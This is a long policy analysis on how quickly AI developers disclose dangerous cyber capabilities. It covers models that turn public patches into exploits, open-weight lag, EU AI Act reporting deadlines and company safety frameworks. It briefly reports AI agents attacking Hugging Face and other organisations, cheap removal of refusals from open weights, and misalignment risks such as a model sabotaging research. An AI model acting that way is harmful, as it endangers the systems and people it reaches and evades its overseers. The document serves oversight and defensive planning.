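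Attackers also used to need much of this time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. To measure how much AI shortens the work, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the public code changes from 18 Firefox patches, without the security advisories or bug reports. They first asked for code that would crash the unpatched version but not the patched one, then for an exploit that could read a secret file. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. It also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows patches without access to the source code, for about $15,700 in computing charges.

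An attacker with the model could have had that first Firefox exploit 18 days before users could install the repair, a slack of about −18 days even for someone who updated immediately. Xiao and colleagues tested the browser's JavaScript engine in isolation, and a real attack would also require finding targets and avoiding detection. But an independent result suggests the threat extends to complete browsers and to models anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

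Some defences require only general knowledge of the capability. A software company that knows attackers may soon exploit patches within hours can release updates more often, without knowing which flaw they will choose. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Power network operators may find this harder. jyn notes that updating critical systems often requires physical access or careful staging to avoid downtime, and argues that installing repairs is now harder than finding flaws.

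Software patching times are a poor guide to how quickly biological risks can be reduced. A company that makes DNA to order could probably adjust its screening fairly soon after learning what to look for. Stockpiling protective equipment or preparing hospitals would take much longer. The people responsible for that work would need to know what kind of threat to expect, but not the test questions the model answered.

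### Open weights

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it cannot later end the exposure that publishing them creates. CFG cites work that put the cost of removing a model's refusals as low as $200. About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, jyn reported that another group was distributing a copy with the refusals removed.

Any delay therefore has to come before publication. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's continuing registration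 requirements for their most capable cyber models.

A two-week delay is short compared with the repair times above. Suppose a partner found a serious flaw on the first day, the maintainer took two weeks to patch it, and users then waited 19 days for the release, as with Firefox. Users would get the repair on day 33, 19 days after the weights became public. The delay could still help partners protect their own systems, and it gave everyone else two weeks' notice of the publication date. But a developer that wants outside software repaired before it publishes weights would need to wait months.

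Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack from OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes such systems could prevent millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated and says that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since a company with good security staff can start using a new model almost at once. Notice before publication matters most to organisations that need longer to do so.

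### How long a head start lasts

A developer that restricts its own model can give defenders a head start only until somebody else offers the same capability with fewer restrictions. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months.

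AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared the cyber capabilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. It used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or reconstructing how a program works, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models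 because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

Cost may matter to attackers as much as the date. At advertised prices, a full run of the network exercise cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

In October, Epoch AI used its own cyber index to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since AISI's test, because the two organisations used different tasks and models. The gap also varies by skill. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Defenders may therefore have less time to prepare for models that find flaws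 than for models that produce working attacks.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected open models to catch up in finding bugs in about six months. The blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought one to two years was more realistic for matching Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score came only four months after Mythos Preview, which supports Stamos's estimate for finding bugs. Its weaker exploit score and Epoch's longer lag suggest that matching the whole model will take longer.

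A closed rival can arrive much sooner. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that sceptics cite the lack of a catastrophe after its release. One possible reason is that a closed rival can have its own safeguards, so its release does not expose defenders in the same way as an open model's. Attackers may also achieve less in practice than the benchmarks suggest, or the harm may take longer to appear.

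If defenders learn of a capability when a closed model is released and an open model matches it four months later, those who need 90 days have about 30 days to spare. Those who need a year, perhaps because they must replace old equipment, fall about eight months short. Even a seven-month lag would leave them five months short. These lags are measured from the closed model's release, so disclosing the capability before then would give defenders more time. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, so disclosure at that point would have given defenders six more weeks.

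### What software-flaw disclosure can teach

Security researchers already have a custom for disclosing information that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) follows the industry's usual 90-day limit. Anthropic tells the software's maintainer about a flaw as soon as possible, then aims to share details publicly after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. It may allow 14 extra days if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days. After a patch comes out, it generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

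AI developers could benefit from copying parts of how software flaws are disclosed. The people who can reduce the harm hear first, the deadline gives them a reason to hurry, and the period shortens once exposure has begun. But the customary 90 days is meant for repairing one flaw. If a model finds thousands, the reports will queue, and some maintainers may not have received one by day 90.

Defending against a model's capability also takes longer than fixing a software flaw. Work on a flaw is largely over once most users have installed a patch, but outsiders can't remove a capability, so they have to maintain their defences for as long as someone can use the model, and update them when a better model appears.

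In software security, the researcher who finds a flaw often doesn't work for the software's maker and can publish if the maker does nothing. An AI developer usually discovers a capability in its own product and has a commercial interest in the release date. Unless outside testers, regulators or employees also know about the capability, nobody can hold the developer to a deadline.

Keeping a capability secret is also less useful than keeping a flaw secret. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Attackers could use those details immediately. Disclosing that an unreleased model can find browser flaws gives attackers little they can use without the model, though it may encourage theft of the model or prompt rivals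 to train for the same skill.

The developer of an unreleased AI model can give defenders more time by postponing release, at least until another model matches its capabilities. A software maintainer can only work faster, because a flaw is usually already on users' devices when someone finds it.

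## What EU law requires developers to report, and when

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission early notice, based on training compute, that a company is training a large model. Companies that sign a voluntary code also commit to report later on what the model can do, by a date that depends on its European launch. Neither requirement depends on when the developer discovers what the model can do, so the Commission can know about a model before it exists and still wait months for evidence of its abilities.

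### The Act, the guidelines and the Code

The Act binds any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means first making it available for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. This includes offering the model as a download or through an interface that other companies' software can use. If a developer launches a model in the United States in June and in Europe in September, any deadline that depends on placement on the EU market runs from September.

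The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models and intends to apply its own interpretation, so a company that disagrees may end up arguing its case in court.

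Most of the detailed deadlines come from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act but does not prove that it does. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories on the Commission's published list. The AI Office says in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most providers of the most advanced models have signed. Those that have not must show the Commission that they have another adequate way of complying.

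The fixed date for a report on capabilities comes from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed it has no equivalent deadline. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The article sets no date for sending evaluation results to the AI Office. The provider must also keep technical documentation, but according to the European Commission it hands this over only when the AI Office asks.

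### Notification before training

A provider must notify the European Commission when its model has, or will have, "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the notification "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.

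Although the condition refers to capability, compute triggers the notification in practice. The Commission can add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it does, the guidelines list only two triggers: the 10^25 FLOP figure and a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Finding that a model can exploit flaws in web browsers does not oblige its developer to notify the Commission, though the developer has probably already done so on the basis of compute. A smaller model could be just as dangerous without reaching the figure. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but somebody first has to bring the model to its attention.

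Notification can be due before training starts. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins then. If it does not, the developer has to keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if it learns that the total will exceed the threshold.

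A notice this early can include little information about what the model can do. Under the guidelines, the developer should give its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations. It doesn't have to include test results, expected dangerous capabilities or planned safeguards. The AI Office can use the notice to work out which companies are training large models and to prepare questions for them, but it can't tell from the compute figure which models will help with biological weapons or be unusually good at cyber attacks.

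A provider can contest the classification in the same notification by arguing that the model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities. It should then supply the actual or forecast benchmark results available to it, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission therefore gets the most information about capabilities from providers that claim their models are less capable. Planned safeguards are not a valid reason for leaving the class, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must manage. Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's obligations.

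The Commission also expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise as the most advanced models improve. Suppose a closed model can exploit browsers, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. The open-weight model's developer could argue that, by then, its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission might well reject that argument, and it can consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Still, the dispute would be about how the model compares with its rivals, even though the risk to a browser maker depends on what the model can do.

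A developer may not have to notify the Commission again about later versions of a model. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If months of further training on the same base produced a version with much better cyber skills, the original notification would apparently still cover it, even though its compute estimate was made before anyone knew about those skills.

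Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The article doesn't require the list to describe what the models can do.

### What signatories report under the Code

The first document a signatory gives the AI Office is its Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, the signatory sets risk tiers and describes the protections it would need at each. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For example, a company might write that it expects to reach its next cyber tier between October 2026 and March 2027. It can give a range or a probability distribution, but has to explain its assumptions.

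This forecast is the earliest information about dangerous capabilities that signatories must give the AI Office. They must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model and no later than two weeks before placing that model on the market. They must then give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. For a company's first notified model, the forecast may therefore arrive during pre-training.

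For later models, the company may already have a confirmed Framework. It must reassess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. A material change in one of its models' capabilities can be such a reason. Discovering one could therefore lead the company to revise the Framework, and it would have to send the revision to the AI Office within five business days of finalizing it. But the revision would mainly describe the company's procedures and updated forecasts, and the Code requires it only "without undue delay" after the reassessment. Recent forecasts of cyber progress have been too low, so a forecast that is nearly a year old could be badly wrong.

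During development, signatories run quick tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute or before more staff get access. If the results are worrying, they have to test further and may have to do a full risk assessment. Measure 1.2 does not require them to send the results to the AI Office at that point, but they keep detailed records of evaluations, which the AI Office can ask to see. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply only if the model has been involved in actual harm, such as a cyber attack or the theft of its weights.

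Before placing a model on the market, the signatory must complete a full assessment of its risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Under Measure 7.7, it gives the AI Office its main report, the Model Report, by the time it places the model on the market. The report includes the signatory's argument that the risks are acceptable and any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office receives it without redactions unless national security law requires them. For example, an American company might have to withhold details of the most dangerous results if the US government classified them.

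A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The signatory must then send an interim report without delay. This must include its argument that the risks are acceptable and any developments that materially change the wider risks, such as a much more efficient training method. It can leave outside evaluators' reports for the full version. For up to three weeks after the launch, the AI Office may therefore have the signatory's argument without the independent evidence that would help assess it.

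Under Measure 7.3, signatories also describe in the Model Report how they plan to develop the model over the following six months and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capability. So the AI Office can get some warning about an unreleased model from the report on its predecessor.

Updates might make that warning more current. A signatory must update its report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. If it sent the report on an older model on 15 January, an update on 15 July could mention a dangerous capability that testers had found in the next model two weeks earlier. But the signatory can skip the update if the older model hasn't changed, or if it will launch a more capable one in less than a month. The outlook is also meant to be high-level, so the AI Office might learn only that the next model will have "stronger cyber skills".

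A signatory must also revise a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety argument no longer holds, perhaps because further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use has changed what the model can do. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for this. If the signatory deliberately changes a model and offers the new version to customers, it must finish the assessment and update the report before putting that version on the market. It has five business days from confirming the update to give the AI Office access to the report, so customers could get the new version a few days before the regulator sees the report.

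The public is entitled to less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the measure sets no deadline for publication. The Act itself requires developers to give companies that build products on a model documentation about its capabilities and limits, but this too applies only to models placed on the market.

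### A worked calendar

Suppose a signatory estimates on 2 March 2026 that a new model will need 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The signatory has no Framework yet and meets each deadline on the last permitted day. Its testers discover a dangerous capability on 1 July, and it places the model on the EU market on 1 September.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer estimates training compute | Nothing yet |
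| 16 March | Deadline for notification | The compute estimate and the method behind it |
| 13 April | Deadline for confirming the Framework | Nothing yet |
| 20 April | Deadline for giving access to the Framework | Risk tiers, planned tests and protections, and forecasts |
| 1 July | Discovery | Nothing required at once |
| 1 September | Placing on the market | The full Model Report, or an interim one |
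| 22 September | Last day for a delayed report | The full Model Report |

The AI Office gets the full report 62 days after discovery, or 83 days if the company uses the extra time. By 1 September, the office has known about the model for 169 days. It might learn of the capability earlier in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The office prefers these to formal enforcement. A cooperative company could raise the matter in July, but no deadline requires it to do so before launch.

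A signatory must also confirm its Framework two weeks before launch, but that rule makes no difference here because 18 August is later than 13 April. It would matter if the developer learned only in the last stages of training that its compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP, because notification, Framework and launch could then fall within a few weeks of each other.

The discovery might worry the company enough that it delays the launch until 1 November to build better safeguards. The delay is sensible, but it also moves the deadline for the Model Report to 123 days after the discovery. The AI Office would therefore wait longer for results that are worrying enough to delay a launch.

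There are good reasons to want a report at launch. By September the AI Office can read about the version that customers will use. A report written on 1 July would describe an unfinished model without its final safeguards, and some of its findings might be false alarms. The company would also be sharing commercial plans that could change. But the developer could label early findings as provisional, so these reasons don't show that the regulator should hear nothing before launch.

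### Time left to reduce each risk

Whether 62 days matters depends on how the harm would happen. Suppose also that training begins on 1 April, staff start using the model on 15 July and a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model on 1 January 2027. The table shows how many days each disclosure would leave before exposure begins. The slack is that number minus the days the mitigation takes.

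| Route to harm | Exposure begins | Days left if the AI Office learns on 1 July | On 1 September | On 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 1 April | −91 | −153 | −174 |
| Internal deployment | 15 July | 14 | −48 | −69 |
| Misuse by customers | 1 September | 62 | 0 | −21 |
| Release of open weights | 1 September | 62 | 0 | −21 |
| Equally capable open-weight rival | 1 January 2027 | 184 | 122 | 101 |

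Even a report on the day of discovery comes too late to prevent theft during the first three months. The notification reaches the Commission on 16 March, 16 days before training begins. It is the only EU deadline early enough to help prevent theft, and the AI Office could respond by asking how the company will guard the weights. The company's plans for security at each risk tier follow on 20 April, 19 days into training. The duty to secure the model also begins before the Model Report is due, because the Commission regards cybersecurity as an obligation, where appropriate, throughout the model's life, beginning with the main pre-training run. The Act can therefore reduce the risk of theft through the company's own precautions, but the regulator has little information to judge whether they are strong enough.

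For internal deployment, the AI Office receives the Model Report 48 days after staff start using the model. Management already knows about the discovery and can limit what the model has access to. The AI Office can't question management's decision about access before 15 July unless the company volunteers the results or the Office asks for them.

The AI Office receives the report on the same day that customers may get the model, so it has no time to read the report before launch. The Code does not require the Office's approval before launch either. If the Office found a serious problem, it would have to seek a restriction or withdrawal while people were already using the model. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk have the same duties as others, because the open-source exemptions do not cover those models. But same-day reporting suits open models least, because even a successful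 withdrawal would come too late after the weights were released.

Outside defenders are worse off. If software maintainers need 90 days and learn of the capability on 1 September, their slack is −90 days against misuse by customers and 32 days against the rival model, or 11 days against the rival model if they learn on 22 September. These figures assume that someone tells the maintainers on the day the AI Office gets the report. But the AI Office has to treat the report as confidential, and a maintainer would probably hear about a particular flaw from the developer, through the usual disclosure of software flaws. The Model Report helps the AI Office supervise the company, but whether it helps defenders depends on what the company or the AI Office does next.

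### Models used only inside the company

The reporting timeline changes again if a company never sells the model. Lawyers can plausibly argue either that the Act covers such a model or that it does not.

On one reading of the Act, a company using a new model solely to speed up its own research need not send a Model Report. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, says that the obligations apply once a model is on the market. The Act also covers AI systems, the complete products built around models, when a company places them on the market or "puts them into service", which can include the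 company's own use, but for models it mentions only placing on the market.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues for the broader reading while accepting that the question remains open. Staff at a leading developer usually use a model inside software that gives it tools, permissions and access to company data, and the model and software together are an AI system. Supplying a system for one's own use in the Union counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, if a provider integrates its own model into such a system, the model should count as placed on the market. Article 2(8) would then exclude only the work done before internal deployment, and the obligations would begin when staff started using the model.

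Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers, limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The recital itself, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The most capable internal models are therefore the least likely to qualify for the exception. A company's research model might not qualify even without systemic risk. If the company relies on the model to write the code for its commercial products, it would have trouble claiming that the model is not essential to them.

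A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act elsewhere distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes the same analysis, compares the exemption to EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work on a laboratory scale. A model built purely to study how neural networks operate might qualify, but one that helps train the company's next product probably would not. Apollo accepts that the Commission could read the exemption more widely, to include research on the scale of a particle accelerator.

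One weakness of the broader reading is that it relies heavily on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but is not itself a rule. Anyone defending this reading also has to explain why the legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models. And "own use in the Union" does not obviously describe engineers using a model in San Francisco. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if the company gave staff in a European office access to the model, or if they used its output. A company could reduce that risk by keeping the model and its output away from its European staff, though this would hinder their work somewhat.

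The Code is clearer that internal use matters. Signatories write their Frameworks with the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using" in mind, and the glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself. Under Measure 4.2, they continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.1, they report how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But that report is still not due until the model is placed on the market. A signatory that accepted the narrower reading could therefore have to manage an internal model's risks without a deadline for reporting on them.

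Under the broader reading, the Model Report in the worked calendar would be due on 15 July, when internal deployment begins, instead of 1 September, so the AI Office would have it 14 days after discovery. Under the narrower reading, a company that decided in July never to launch the model would not have to submit a Model Report on it. The Commission would still have the March notification, with its estimate of the compute.

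Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is reasonable advice about customers, but a company could follow it and still keep the model for its own research. Whether the AI Office received a report would then depend on how the dispute over internal deployment was resolved.

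### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that fails to notify the Commission can be fined under Article 101. A late Model Report breaks a commitment in the Code, but the Commission would presumably have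 to show that the company had also breached the Act before fining it.

The deadlines have not changed. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned certain systems that generate sexual images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the consolidated text of 27 July marks no change to Article 52. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has published answers to questions about how the compute thresholds relate to systemic risk.

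The Commission first used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, which must be too late if Borak's report is correct. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) says the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the recipients. A later cash.ch report identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

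Some of the companies may not have been asked about dangerous capabilities. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after launch, went to an undisclosed number of developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models. The other, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

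Article 91 lets the Commission ask for documents and information it needs to check compliance. The Commission has to state the purpose of each request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. In principle, this partly fills the gap between discovery and launch. In the worked calendar, the AI Office could have demanded the July results as early as 2 August, 30 days before the Code makes them due. In practice, the Office has to know what to ask about. The first requests came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Answers also take time to arrive and assess. On 11 October, 46 days after Borak's report, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

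If written answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Earlier in the year, it had to rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview without obtaining access, while OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. The Commission can now require access, but it also needs a secure place to run the tests and people able to run them. By September it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen said in October that it was also drawing on a scientific panel of 60 experts and advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

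## What companies' own policies promise, and when they deliver it

Under EU law, a developer can wait months after discovering a dangerous capability before first reporting it to the AI Office. A company could promise earlier disclosure in its own safety framework, but the large American developers still mostly wait until they release a model to tell the public about it. Anthropic also publishes reports every few months and, for some internal models, within 30 days of a finding. But under its policy, these reports go to the public, and the company doesn't promise to warn any government earlier.

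### The frameworks in force

Companies revise these documents often, so a promise can change before it falls due. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its practices under the EU Code. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

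The table compares the three companies' policies. The entries on the AI Office come from the Code of Practice, which all three have signed.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers testing? | A Risk Report every 3–6 months, release of a significantly more capable model, or a riskier internal model | Plans to release a frontier model, or a large jump in capability | Checks "throughout the model lifecycle" |
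| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes, if misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those already reported | Yes, including some agents that only staff use | Yes, more fully since September 2025 |
| Who inside the company learns? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and a trust; at least 200 staff see the full report | Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership | Internal reviewers |
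| Which government learns, and when? | AI Office, normally by EU launch; no separate promise | AI Office, normally by EU launch | AI Office, normally by EU launch; "aims" to tell authorities about unmitigated, material risks, with no deadline |
| When does the public learn? | Every 3–6 months, at some releases, and within 30 days of some internal findings | "With each frontier model release" | Summaries under the Code where necessary, with no deadline |
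| What if safeguards are not ready? | A promise to delay in two competitive situations | No release at "High"; safeguards also needed during development at "Critical" | Mitigation plans, with the company judging whether they are enough |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level while it is still in development, which immediately affects what staff can do with it. But OpenAI promises to publish results only when it releases a model, so the public may learn of a Critical finding much later unless the company chooses to speak earlier, as it did with Astra in August. OpenAI has also said it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to internal deployment but objected that OpenAI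 doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind widened its oversight of internal deployments in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.1 then raised the security standard for models that people could misuse and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

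In April 2026, Meta replaced its policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber security and loss of control. Meta said it had tested its Muse Spark model extensively under the new framework before deployment, Fortune (2026) reported. xAI also has a framework, and METR included an earlier version of it in a comparison of twelve developers.

The wording of a promise affects whether outsiders can hold a company to it. Anthropic says it "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months, and outsiders can check whether it has. It also says it will "work toward a practice of" seeking outside review of those reports, which it could do for years without reaching that goal or breaking its promise. Commitments that Google phrases as "aims" are similarly hard to break.

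A company can miss or change a deadline it sets for itself. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The reason was sensible, but the longer interval also meant that a dangerous capability could go unnoticed for longer. Under the current policy, Anthropic can publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

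### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A system card describes one model, usually when the company releases it. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and certain internal ones. In it, the company sets out what could go wrong, what its models can do, which mitigations it has, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also explain any decision since the last report to use a riskier model internally, and any departure from the mitigations it had described.

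The main advantage of a periodic report is that postponing a release does not postpone the report, whereas it would postpone a Model Report under the EU Code. The next Risk Report is still due within six months of the last.

Anthropic's reports can be up to six months apart, but a new model can be in use inside the company for longer than that before a report covers it. Since July 2026, each report has only had to describe the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on 31 August with a coverage date of 1 August, and staff started using a new model on 2 August, the report could leave that model out. The next report might not appear until 28 February, 210 days after internal use began.

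A separate rule requires Anthropic to publish sooner for some models. If it determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The misalignment risk is that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own, for example by sabotaging the company's research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when evidence first appears or internal use begins.

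The 30-day rule also leaves out much of what governments and defenders would want to know. An internal model would not trigger the rule just by becoming much better at helping to make biological weapons. Learning to break into web browsers would not trigger it either, since the policy has no separate threshold for cyber attacks.

Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later. If today's rule had applied and Anthropic had determined on the first day that the model posed much greater misalignment or research risks, it would have had to publish an analysis by 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. The rule would not have required it to publish anything before release about the model's ability to exploit software flaws, the capability that mattered most to outside defenders.

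Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report before outsiders can comment on it. They then send it "promptly" to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers what the policy calls a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may come more than a month after management has approved the report and any plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will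 try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

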